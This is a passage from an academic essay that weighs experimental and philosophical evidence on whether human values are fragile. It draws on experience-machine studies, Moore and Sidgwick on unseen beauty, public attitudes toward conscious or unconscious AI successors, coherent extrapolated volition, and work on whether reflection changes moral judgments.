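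In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr tested the claim of expertise by giving philosophers and lay people several versions of the machine. Earlier work had found that some lay people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Philosophers were also inconsistent across versions, only slightly less so than lay people. Nor were they better at imagining the case as described. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of lay people gave reasons that showed they had failed to do so. One philosopher, for example, wrote that they could not ignore their husband and son.

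So the philosophers' 77% deserves no special weight as evidence about the value of reality. Many philosophers probably also learned from textbooks that the machine refutes hedonism, and may have repeated the standard answer.

### Rowland's defence of the case against hedonism

De Brigard and Weijers both concluded that people's answers give no strong reason to reject hedonism. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replied that people who choose the machine need not be hedonists. They may hold what he calls Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, the view that reality is good in itself but a great deal of pleasure can outweigh it. He thinks De Brigard's results favour this reading, because far more people preferred the machine to a real life in prison than to one in Monaco.

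To find out whether reality counts at all, Rowland rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally happy and equally long. Half of Boris's best experiences had now come from real life and half from the machine. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

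The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the study as badly flawed because it gave participants no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland had a partial answer, because he asked all 73 participants to explain their choice. Only one said it made no difference, and most said something about reality mattering in itself.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, raise a harder objection to any comparison of equally pleasant lives. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life, because doing so gives up no pleasure and there is a 5% chance that reality matters. People can therefore choose the real life while valuing reality very little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good test has to make people sacrifice a significant amount of one good to get the other.

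Rowland's result is decent evidence that most people give reality some weight, which is enough for his purpose if ordinary intuitions count against hedonism. It doesn't support the fragility thesis, because all three valuations in the table predict the same result. With 5 units of pleasure in each life, the real life scores higher than the machine life by 15 to 5, 10 to 5 and 25 to 0. To test fragility, we would need to know how much better people think the real life is, and Rowland did not ask them that.

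### How much a deceived life is worth

Ratings can show whether people treat a happy but deceived life as nearly worthless or only as flawed. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues) describes a study by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron in which people rated the life of a cheerful, satisfied man before and after learning that his family and friends secretly despise him. His feelings dominated the ratings, whether people were asked if his life was happy, good or enviable. The deception counted for more when people judged whether he was "doing well" or had a good life than when they judged whether he was happy.

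Kneer and Haybron then varied feelings and circumstances independently, making each either good or bad. Feelings again had much the larger effect, although the effect of circumstances was "sizeable". If contact with reality were essential, a happy man unaware of his bad circumstances should have been rated almost as low as a miserable one. But his deception is much milder than the machine's. He is wrong about his relationships but right about his house, his job and the weather, so his contact with reality is low in only one respect.

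Bronsteen and colleagues added a third factor, whether people get what they want. Their respondents rated how well life had gone for a painter called Richard on a scale from 1 to 7. Different versions of the story changed his happiness, his fame or whether he had ever wanted to be a painter. All three affected the ratings, happiness especially. Because each version changed one factor and held the others constant, the study can't show whether the factors are complements. In a second study, the researchers set happiness against the other two factors and again found that people gave weight to all three, and the most to happiness. One would expect the opposite if people thought happiness was worthless without reality or achievement.

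### Putting a price on authenticity

Almost every experiment on the machine makes a single offer, and Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, points out that respondents could choose only one of two answers. An experiment by Gonzalo Arrieta Zefferino comes closer to a real compensation test. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a database where economists describe experiments, participants make decisions for another person, Alex, who will receive two books by famous economists. The books contain either genuine handwritten notes from the authors to Alex or fake ones, and nobody will ever be able to tell them apart by looking. Alex prefers the genuine notes.

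Participants chose whether Alex would get genuine notes or fake notes plus some extra money, in steps from $1 to $50. They did this for a case in which Alex would learn which notes he had and for one in which he wouldn't. Someone who thinks only beliefs matter should give up none of the extra money for genuine notes that Alex can't recognize, while someone who thinks only the truth matters should give up the same amount in both cases.

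*What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (Arrieta Zefferino) reports that 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% cared about both his beliefs and the facts. People therefore differ greatly even about a minor good, though the average participant put a positive price on true beliefs.

This design can distinguish a low price from a high one, but $50 is too little to show that no price exists. Participants also spend the extra money in the real world, so accepting it doesn't mean choosing a life without reality. They also answered Nozick's question, to test whether people who pay more for genuine notes are more likely to refuse the machine.

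### A whole future of machines

Most of these experiments ask what is best for one person, while the fragility thesis is about the worth of a whole future. Someone might think that Boris should plug in and still be appalled by a world where everyone has, with nobody left to discover anything. Inglis (2021) came closer to testing the thesis in an experiment at a Chinese university. He described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. Only 5.3% said yes.

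This is the strongest rejection that any version has produced, and it concerns an outcome that people worried about AI often mention. But the description removed apparent friends, apparent discoveries and variety as well as contact with reality, so the result can't show which of these missing goods people minded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that readers might have found such an existence disgusting because of the comparison with heroin, or boring even though the description excludes boredom. The question also combines two judgments, so a person who thinks the future would be fairly good, but that humanity should aim higher, would have to answer no. Inglis would have learned more about fragility by asking people to choose between that future and extinction.

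### How many people could regard reality as essential

People who regard contact with reality as essential should choose the real life in every version where it contains some of every other essential good. The share who choose reality is therefore a rough upper limit on the share who regard it as essential.

| Version | People asked | Chose the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's own story | 79 students | 16% | 84% |
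| Nozick's question | 1,642 philosophers | 13% | 77% |
| Machine for one person | 140 Americans online | 42% | 58% |
| Stranger who has spent half his life in the machine | About 80 students | 55% | 45% |
| Family and friends already in machines | 101 Americans online | 68% | 32% |
| Already in the machine, with a real life in prison | 24 students | 87% | 13% |

In several versions, 42% or more of people accepted the machine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that contact with reality is essential for everyone. Mistakes can't explain that much acceptance. In Rowland's experiment, where nobody had a good reason to choose the machine, 8 of 81 people did, which suggests an error rate of about 10%. Errors at that rate could account for much of the 13% and 16% acceptance in the first two rows, so the refusals of Nozick's own story are compatible with almost everyone treating reality as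 essential, but equally compatible with nobody doing so.

The limits become less reliable further down the table. In the last row, status quo bias favours the machine, so some people who regard reality as essential may have chosen to stay. Different people also answered the question in each row, so we don't know whether the 32% who refused when their families had gone would also have chosen prison. If their answers were stable, the share of people who regard contact with reality as essential would be at most about a third, and perhaps much less.

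### Which versions come closest

Versions that make the real life worse best distinguish an essential good from a ceiling on pleasure. De Brigard set the real life in prison and Weijers removed family and friends from it, and both found that many more people accepted the machine. Arrieta Zefferino's version best distinguishes an essential good from a heavily weighted one, because the same person answers each time the compensation is raised.

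Nozick suggested two further machines that could show which of the missing goods matters most to people. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* explains that a transformation machine would turn people into whatever kind of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would make the results of what they seemed to be doing happen in the real world. Someone who refuses the experience machine alone but accepts it together with the result machine cares about making a difference, and may not mind being deceived.

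None of these experiments raises the machine's pleasure step by step. A researcher could offer the same people machines twice, ten times and a hundred times as enjoyable as their present lives, then repeat the offers with an unhappy real life as the alternative. The pattern of refusals would distinguish between the three valuations in the first table. To counter status quo bias, half the respondents would imagine already living in the machine.

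## Worlds in which nobody is conscious

The experience machine keeps a person's experiences but takes away the world they seem to be about. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined roughly the reverse. A civilization builds things far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but none of its members is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. Bostrom called it "a Disneyland with no children". He feared that competition could produce this against everyone's wishes, because consciousness may not be the most efficient way to get work done.

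Most readers will probably judge this civilization worthless, even if its works are splendid. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the same judgment about a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, writing that a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

Bostrom, though, also stipulates that nobody's welfare matters, which rules out the view that unconscious beings can matter. *On the Moral Patiency of Non-Sentient Beings (Part 1)* defends that view on the grounds that having goals and making choices is more basic than having experiences. Someone who agrees could value a civilization of unconscious agents and still accept Bostrom's verdict on his case. A fair test should assume only that nobody is conscious.

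### Three explanations of the verdict

People who judge the empty civilization worthless might have any of three reasons. They may think the values of good experiences and of achievements such as discoveries multiply, so the total is zero without experiences. They may think nothing else is good unless someone is conscious, so a discovery is good for its own sake, but only if someone is there to know about it. Or they may care about discoveries only because they lead to good experiences, which nobody in this civilization can have.

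The philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the question of whether we value a thing as an end or as a means from the question of whether its value lies in the thing itself or depends on something else. As Jastrzebski explains in a university thesis, the answers can combine in all four ways, so a thing can be an end even if its value depends on something else. Discoveries are ends of this sort, rather than mere means, if consciousness is a condition for their value.

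Let C be how good people's experiences are and D how much the civilization discovers. The civilization's worth could be C × D if the goods multiply, C if only experience counts, or, if consciousness is a condition for worth, C + D when someone is conscious and 0 when nobody is. All three formulas give the unconscious civilization a worth of 0.

The usual test for an interaction doesn't separate them either. If each good is at 0 or 10, the interaction is positive under both the product (+100) and the condition formula (20 + 0 − 10 − 0 = +10). It can be positive even if only experience counts. For example, if discoveries raise C from 6 to 10 by making people happier, the interaction is 10 + 0 − 6 − 0 = +4.

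Only the view that the two values multiply treats the goods as complements, because it implies that every improvement in people's experiences makes a discovery worth more. If consciousness is just a condition for discoveries to have worth, better experiences add nothing to that worth once someone is conscious, and the two goods may be perfect substitutes. If only experience counts, there is just one good, and the positive interaction merely reflects that discoveries make people happier.

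To separate the explanations, a case must change the discoveries without changing how anyone feels. Suppose a million people follow the work of scientific machines with great interest. In one version the machines discover a great deal, and in the other they discover very little and make up the rest, but nobody ever finds out. The table shows how much the real discoveries add to the worth of the whole when D rises from 1 to 10.

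| People's experiences | Product | Condition | Only experience counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody is conscious (C = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly good (C = 1) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Very good (C = 10) | 90 | 9 | 0 |

Someone who doesn't care whether the discoveries are real thinks only experience counts. For everyone else, the researcher can offer the all-or-nothing and one-good gambles, with C and D each at either 1 or 10. If the goods multiply, the all-or-nothing gamble is worth 50.5 and the one-good gamble is worth 10. If consciousness is only a condition and the goods otherwise add, both gambles are worth 11.

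The fragility thesis would be true of consciousness under all three explanations, but they differ on how much value the future loses if anything else is lost. Suppose C and D are both 10 and the discoveries disappear. The future loses all its value if the goods multiply, half if consciousness is a condition, and none if only experience counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no meaningful autonomy or growth. If goods multiply, that future is nearly worthless. If only experience matters, a future of friendship, art and striving might instead be hugely wasteful, because the same resources could have supported more bliss. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns that maximizing total wellbeing across all sentient beings could even mean replacing humans with AIs.

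### A beautiful world that nobody sees

Philosophers disagreed about the value of worlds without consciousness long before the debate about AI. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings", and that knowledge can exist only in minds. He granted that someone may devote their life to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them. But he held that, on reflection, people will think beauty and knowledge worth seeking only to the extent that they lead to happiness or to the perfection of human life.

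G. E. Moore replied in the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), *Hedonism*, which quotes Sidgwick at length. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being can ever see, one with everything they most admire, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other just a heap of filth. Moore thought it better for the beautiful world to exist, and thought we would have a duty to bring it about if we could achieve nothing better. He concluded that beauty itself adds something to the worth of a world, even when people are there to enjoy it.

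The comparison is weaker evidence that unseen beauty is good than it seems. Someone may prefer the beautiful world only because they think filth is bad, so the comparison should include a third option, such as empty space. Choosing beauty also means giving up nothing, so, as with Rowland's two equally happy lives, a person who thinks there is only a small chance that unseen beauty matters should still choose it. And people's pleasure in picturing the beautiful world may affect their answer.

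Moore conceded most of the point in his sixth chapter, *The Ideal*, where he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. Both men therefore thought that a world with nobody in it is worth almost nothing compared with one where people enjoy beautiful things, which is all the fragility thesis needs. They still disagreed about whether consciousness is essential. If unseen beauty is worth a millionth as much as beauty that someone enjoys, and the amounts add, then a million unseen worlds make up for the loss of one that people can see, but if it is worth nothing, no number of unseen worlds is enough. A researcher could test which view people hold by offering them more and more beautiful, unseen planets in exchange for one person's pleasant afternoon.

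Moore thought that enjoying beauty is so valuable because it combines awareness of a thing's beautiful qualities with a fitting emotion towards them. These are complements on his account, since he thought that each has little value without the other. He asked what the emotion that Beethoven's Fifth Symphony excites would be worth to someone who was aware of none of the notes. But awareness and emotion are both states of a conscious mind, so his account concerns what makes an experience good. It doesn't show that consciousness multiplies the value of a discovery or a forest.

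Moore also anticipated the experience machine by about seventy years. He imagined one person spending eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of which is real. He judged this universe greatly inferior to one where the scenery and people exist, partly just because the person's beliefs are false. Yet he counted enjoying beautiful things that do not exist as a great good. He thought losing contact with reality removes much of a world's value, though far less than losing consciousness, which removes nearly all of it.

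### The last man

In 1973, the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) imagined the last human on Earth destroying as much of living nature as he can before he dies. Most people feel that the man does wrong, although no human will be left to miss the forests. Routley took this to show that nature has value of its own, and called the opposite view "human chauvinism", as The Ethics Centre's *The Last Man on Earth* explains.

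The case is poor evidence about a world without consciousness, because the man is conscious and so are many of the animals. The verdict may also be a judgment of his character, since pointless destruction is a sign of bad character whether or not it makes the world worse. The Ethics Centre objects that this gives the wrong reason, like saying that bullying is wrong because it makes you a bad person. But bullying has a victim, and the dispute between Sylvan and his opponents is over whether a forest without animals can be a victim.

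A cleaner version removes the man. Suppose that all conscious life has ended on a forested planet, that none will ever evolve again, and that an asteroid may burn the forest down. Nobody acts badly whether it hits or misses, so people who hope it misses must value something that no one will ever experience. Many philosophers would share that hope. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) surveys a wide range of theories on which nonhuman things, natural or artificial, have value for their own sake.

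### What the public thinks of artificial successors

Opinion polls have mostly asked about people living alongside machines. In a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults, reported in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 59% said they would reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. These answers concern who holds power in a world where the respondents still live. A person could give all three and still think that, once humans are gone, a civilization of conscious machines would be far better than one of unconscious machines.

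Other surveys do mention sentience, usually meaning the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a survey of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. One in five thought that some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In the Blue Rose poll, at most 28% supported legal rights for AI. We would expect this difference if people care about sentience, but the polls were years apart and worded differently. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) concludes that the most common view is that future AIs could be conscious and would then deserve some moral consideration, though less than humans.

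People's behavior fits this pattern less well. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more money by harming an AI. On average, they did so in only about 1.8 of 3 rounds, although they did not think the AI was sentient. Some may believe that unconscious things can matter, but others may just dislike acting cruelly. People also know that animals are sentient and treat many of them badly, so concern and perceived consciousness can each occur without the other.

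Loyalty to humanity can also affect people's judgments. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects replacing humanity even with an AI that scores higher on some measure of value, and prefers a future in which our human descendants spread to other planets more slowly. It accepts a worthy AI successor only if extinction is nearly inevitable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, likewise start from the value of humans as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and consider a successor that could hand this value down if humanity were about to die out. A survey should therefore compare two machine civilizations, because comparing machines with humans would partly measure attachment to humans.

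### Comparing conscious and unconscious successors

No published survey seems to have varied whether humanity's successors are conscious, but researchers could adapt the design in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019). Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Different groups received different information, and the table shows the share who chose the second step.

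| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

People's judgments of extinction evidently depend on the kind of future it prevents. But the last version told readers that extinction would end human life and destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the answers can't show which loss mattered more.

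The adapted survey would begin with humanity dying out peacefully because people can no longer have children, so that respondents focus less on the deaths. No other conscious life remains. Respondents would compare an empty planet, a civilization of unconscious machines that carries on our science and art, and a civilization of conscious machines with exactly the same achievements. Anyone who thinks that achievements are worthless without consciousness should be indifferent between the empty planet and the unconscious machines. The others would take a version of the earlier test for "almost nothing", choosing between the unconscious civilization for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of the conscious civilization and a 99% chance of the empty planet.

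The descriptions must differ only in whether the machines are conscious. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) offers a model. Its 276 American participants read one of two matched sets of facts presenting an AI called Corion as either sentient or not, then the same account of its working day. They then answered questions about how people should treat Corion and how threatening it seemed. The researchers also measured how sentient Corion seemed to participants. That check would matter even more in a study of a whole civilization, because readers told that machines compose symphonies may imagine that somebody enjoys them.

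Consciousness also has several aspects. In its experiments on life-and-death decisions, *Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* separates perception, self-awareness, the unity of experience and the capacity for states such as suffering. A fourth option in the survey could therefore be a civilization of machines that see and understand their discoveries but never feel pleasure or pain. People who think only good feelings count will rank it with the empty planet, while those who think a discovery only needs a conscious witness to be valuable will rank it well above the unconscious machines.

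## From present judgments to idealized values

All the studies so far recorded what people say now. The fragility thesis is about idealized values, what people would value if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully. *Value is Fragile* says that a good future must inherit human "morals and metamorals", and metamorals include the standards people use to judge whether one morality improves on another. Yudkowsky expected a good future to be full of pleasures he could not begin to empathize with, so he would not call a future bad just because people today dislike it. A respondent's horror at a described world supports the thesis only if the respondent would still feel it after reflection.

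### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to decide which values an advanced AI should serve. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would guide the AI only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

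Extrapolation can change desires as well as beliefs. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he thinks never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it.

He uses three terms for the ways extrapolation can go wrong, and all of them apply to the evidence on how goods combine. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, as when it depends on which example a person considers first. "Muddle" means a person's wishes contradict each other, like those of the participants who treated money and years of life as substitutes when gaining them and as complements when losing them. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

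Yudkowsky also used an additive formula to show why a short list of values is dangerous. In his example, human values are a sum of 245 components, and programmers give an AI only the first ten. If each component adds the square root of the resources spent on it, the AI achieves about 20% of the possible total. On the CES scale of the ten-good example, which squares that total, it achieves about 4%. So leaving out most human values can be ruinous even if none of them is essential. The fragility thesis makes the stronger claim that leaving out just one can be ruinous.

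### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had been correcting people's desires in similar ways for more than a century. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the usual reason with a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would not benefit her. The simplest correction is to ask what she would want if she knew all the facts. But as crazy88 and a co-author point out in a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, a fully informed person has different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would not want to look it up because they already know.

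Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Rosati (1995) groups this account with those of Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

Michael Smith analyzed reasons for action similarly in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do in their actual circumstances if they were fully rational. He added that fully rational people would all have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, and that if they would not, there are no such reasons. Railton's account doesn't require this agreement, because each person's good depends only on their own advisor. So on Railton's account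 the fragility thesis could be true by one person's values and false by another's, while on Smith's it would be true for everyone, false for everyone, or neither if fully rational people's desires differed.

### Whether there is one ideal

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. His simplest objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person has many idealized selves, who may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading off their views.

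Sobel also argued that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The advisor would have to live each life, forget it before living the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and regaining so many memories at once might drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as some people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

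Rosati had two further objections, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. The first is that a person may not care what their advisor wants. For example, it takes empathy to understand how one's tactlessness hurts one's friends, and someone without empathy may be unmoved by an advisor who has it. The second is that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would have no stable personality from which to prefer either, since choosing between them means choosing which sensibilities to have. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an advisor impossible, and that her objections don't apply if "full information" means only what the person is capable of knowing.

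Loeb (1995) also rejected these accounts in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Boredom, Yudkowsky's main example, may depend on such limits, since people tire of repetition partly because they get used to things and have little time. A self without those limits might not mind endlessly repeating the same hour, and might prefer it to mediocre variety. In that case, either the boredom example fails or the idealization has removed something human that it should have kept.

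The objections are less serious for coherent extrapolated volition than for Railton's account. Railton wanted to say what a person's good is, so he needs an answer in every case. crazy88 and the co-author treat extrapolation as a way for an AI to find out what people value, so a good approximation is enough. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament, an idea from Bostrom. They grant that this may not solve the "better off dead" problem, and that a parliament with randomly chosen members could contain mostly insane ones.

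Yudkowsky allowed for several endpoints, each best by its own standards, and did not mind which one humanity reached as long as it was a good place to live. But if there are several endpoints, the fragility thesis would be ambiguous. If half of a person's idealized selves regard freedom as essential and half do not, there may be no fact about how bad a future without freedom is by that person's values.

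### From ordinary lives to extreme optimization

Even if everyone's idealized values were the same as their present ones, the experiments would still cover too small a range. Suppose a person values a units of happiness and b units of freedom at min(a, 1,000) + b. In an experiment that varies both goods between 0 and 10, the person's choices will pass every test for perfect substitutes, including the tests at zero. But if a civilization can produce a billion units in total and produces only happiness, it achieves a value of 1,000, about a millionth of what it could have achieved with both.

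Ordinary conditions can also make goods look like complements when they are not. Free people are usually happier, and knowledge helps people live longer and earn more. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that rival theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today because money, education and health promote nearly all the goods. An advanced civilization could produce bliss without friendship or knowledge, so the theories' implications would differ. Respondents who have only seen goods occur together may mistake causal links between them for complementarity in value.

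The low levels in most experiments are also too high. The table shows what a world with full happiness is worth as its freedom shrinks. Happiness and freedom have equal weights, and a worth of 73% means the world is as good as one with 73% of the full amount of both.

| Freedom, as a share of the full amount | Worth at σ = 2 | Worth at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 67% |
| 10% | 43% | 18% |
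| 1% | 30% | 2% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% |

A survey that asks people about losing half their freedom will struggle to distinguish 73% from 67%, even though freedom is essential only in the last column. Reflection can't solve this problem unless people also consider the cases the survey leaves out. Those cases are especially hard to judge if, as Sobel claims, some lives can be judged only from the inside. A person could in principle live for a while without freedom, but nobody can experience a world without consciousness.

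### Whose idealized values

People disagree about how goods combine, as the students in Andreoni and Miller's study did about sharing money, and reflection may not end the disagreement. Because the thesis is about human values, it matters how we get from many people's values to one standard.

In Yudkowsky's first account, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also made it easier to block an outcome than to bring one about. Distant idealized selves could warn people off a mistake, but would need much more agreement to push people towards something they don't understand. Under such rules, a minority who regard contact with reality as essential could keep humanity out of the experience machine. Yudkowsky revised these rules within days because they might make it too hard to adopt better ones.

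He based the extrapolation on everyone alive when it begins and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He argued that basing it on individuals separately would permanently fix the programmers' choice of who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another.

If groups can trade, disagreement about which goods are essential may do little harm. In the ten-good example at σ = 0.5, a future without one good is worth nothing. But if the people who care about that good secure a tenth of its ideal amount, which uses 1% of all resources, the future keeps about 55% of its value by their standards. People who treat the good as replaceable should be willing to give up that 1% for little in return. So even if some people's idealized values are fragile, a future that gives those people a small share may be far from worthless to them.

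### Does reflection make values add up?

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that people who think systematically about value should treat the worth of a whole as the sum of the worths of its ultimate parts. When values seem not to add, he thinks one should look for a good missing from the list. He likes cycling and music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus. Kant supposedly held that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, and Schwarz thinks the missing value there is that people get what they deserve.

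Adding up the values of parts relies on separability, which requires that replacing one part of a whole with another change the worth of the whole in the same direction, whatever the other parts are. If a replacement sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, the description of the parts is incomplete. Given some technical assumptions, separability guarantees that we can assign each part a number so that the sums rank the wholes correctly.

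Schwarz doesn't claim that reflection will make people more willing to trade goods, and he says that additivity is compatible with any assignment of value to complete descriptions of the world. Suppose someone rates a world with both happiness and freedom at 9 and worlds missing either or both at 1. The interaction disappears if we count being happy and free together as a further good that adds 8, and happiness and freedom add nothing separately. The values add up correctly, but a future without freedom is still worth 1, because the fragility now comes from the list of goods instead of the rule for combining them.

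Evidence about present judgments can still show which interactions would survive optimization. Schwarz's dislike of music on a bicycle depends on his limited attention, and a mind that could attend to both would lose nothing by combining them. If someone objects to happiness without freedom only because they suspect such happiness is shallow or forced, a future with deep, unforced happiness would meet the objection even without freedom. If they would still object to that future, they value the combination itself.

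The technical assumptions can fail too. Additivity normally requires that one can reach any intermediate worth by adjusting a single part. A commenter on Schwarz's post imagined that the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, which leaves a gap between two ranges of possible worths. Schwarz replied that the requirement may not be a serious constraint, since one can often fill such gaps with further imagined cases. There would be a similar gap if any freedom at all were better than any amount of happiness without it.

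Others deny that human values split into parts that add up, even on reflection. Some wholes depend on everything going right, and one player badly out of tune can spoil a concert. The mathematics of rational choice doesn't rule this out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences over gambles can be represented as a sum of the utilities of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. John Harsanyi used further assumptions to derive a sum of utilities across people. Neither theorem implies that the values of the goods within an outcome add up.

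The value of a life need not be the sum of the values of its parts. The philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that a period's contribution to a life depends on how its events fit together. A life that rises from a deprived childhood to later success can be better than one that declines, even if their good moments are equal. Schwarz could list the shape of a life as another good. The disagreement would then be mostly about whether to count that shape as one of the parts, and an optimizer that ignored it would lose the same value either way.

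### Would reflective people be easier to satisfy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to think so. They call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if it counts only a narrow range. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on views where value grows in proportion to resources without limit, a superb civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

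A view can put a ceiling on worth without being easygoing. If it sets separate ceilings for good and bad things, a vast civilization can get nearly all the available good, but one solar system's worth of bad spread across it can cancel more than half of that good. The view becomes easygoing if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling. But then adding one happy solar system to a future with a million good galaxies and a million equally bad ones takes that future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, so they doubt that people would settle on such a view.

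They also compare people's hopes for the future to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to want more shortly after getting what one wanted. People who reached a society that had seemed ideal would notice its faults, so the ideal is probably further away than it looks.

This argument is about which theories are plausible, and no one has observed which of them people adopt after reflection. The treadmill analogy could also support the opposite conclusion, because people adapt to losses as well as gains and so may overestimate how bad it would be to live without a good. Fussiness concerns how far a future falls short of the best. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a happy, free society confined to the solar system is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two views with ceilings. Averaging these values with equal weight on each view gives a little over 0.5. Moorhouse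 and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it gives the views with ceilings too much weight, and the answer changes greatly with the method of combining the views.

### What happens when people think harder

In *On Second Thought* (2021), Markus Kneer, David Colaço, Joshua Alexander and Edouard Machery directly tested whether reflection changes people's judgments about thought experiments. They were responding to philosophers who say that only careful judgments count as evidence. In five studies with more than 1,800 people, they encouraged some participants to think more carefully, and those participants gave much the same answers as the others. The cases were mostly about knowledge and the meaning of names, and people may have less to reconsider on those topics than in their views about a good life.

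Reflection didn't remove known distortions either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave people moral dilemmas in different orders and described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Making people wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not shrink the effects of order or wording, and philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. In an earlier study, the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. This is a problem for the hope of a unique ideal, because people who build principles out of cases may reach different principles depending on which cases they consider first.

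Arguments can have more effect than a request to think. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, gave people a strong or a weak argument for accepting a harmless act that most found wrong. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only if they had a couple of minutes to consider it. In Baron and Leshner's work on protected values, people likewise gave up absolute refusals after considering counterexamples.

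The experiment closest to the question of how value combines, in *Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), found that people care about both the total and the average welfare of a population. Some preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the rest, much like the readers who rated a terrible life higher when it had extra years that were less bad. Participants prompted to reflect preferred the better total more strongly, so averaging may be partly a habit that reflection weakens. But adding people to a population is different from trading freedom for happiness, and a preference for larger totals is compatible with any view about the goods within a life.

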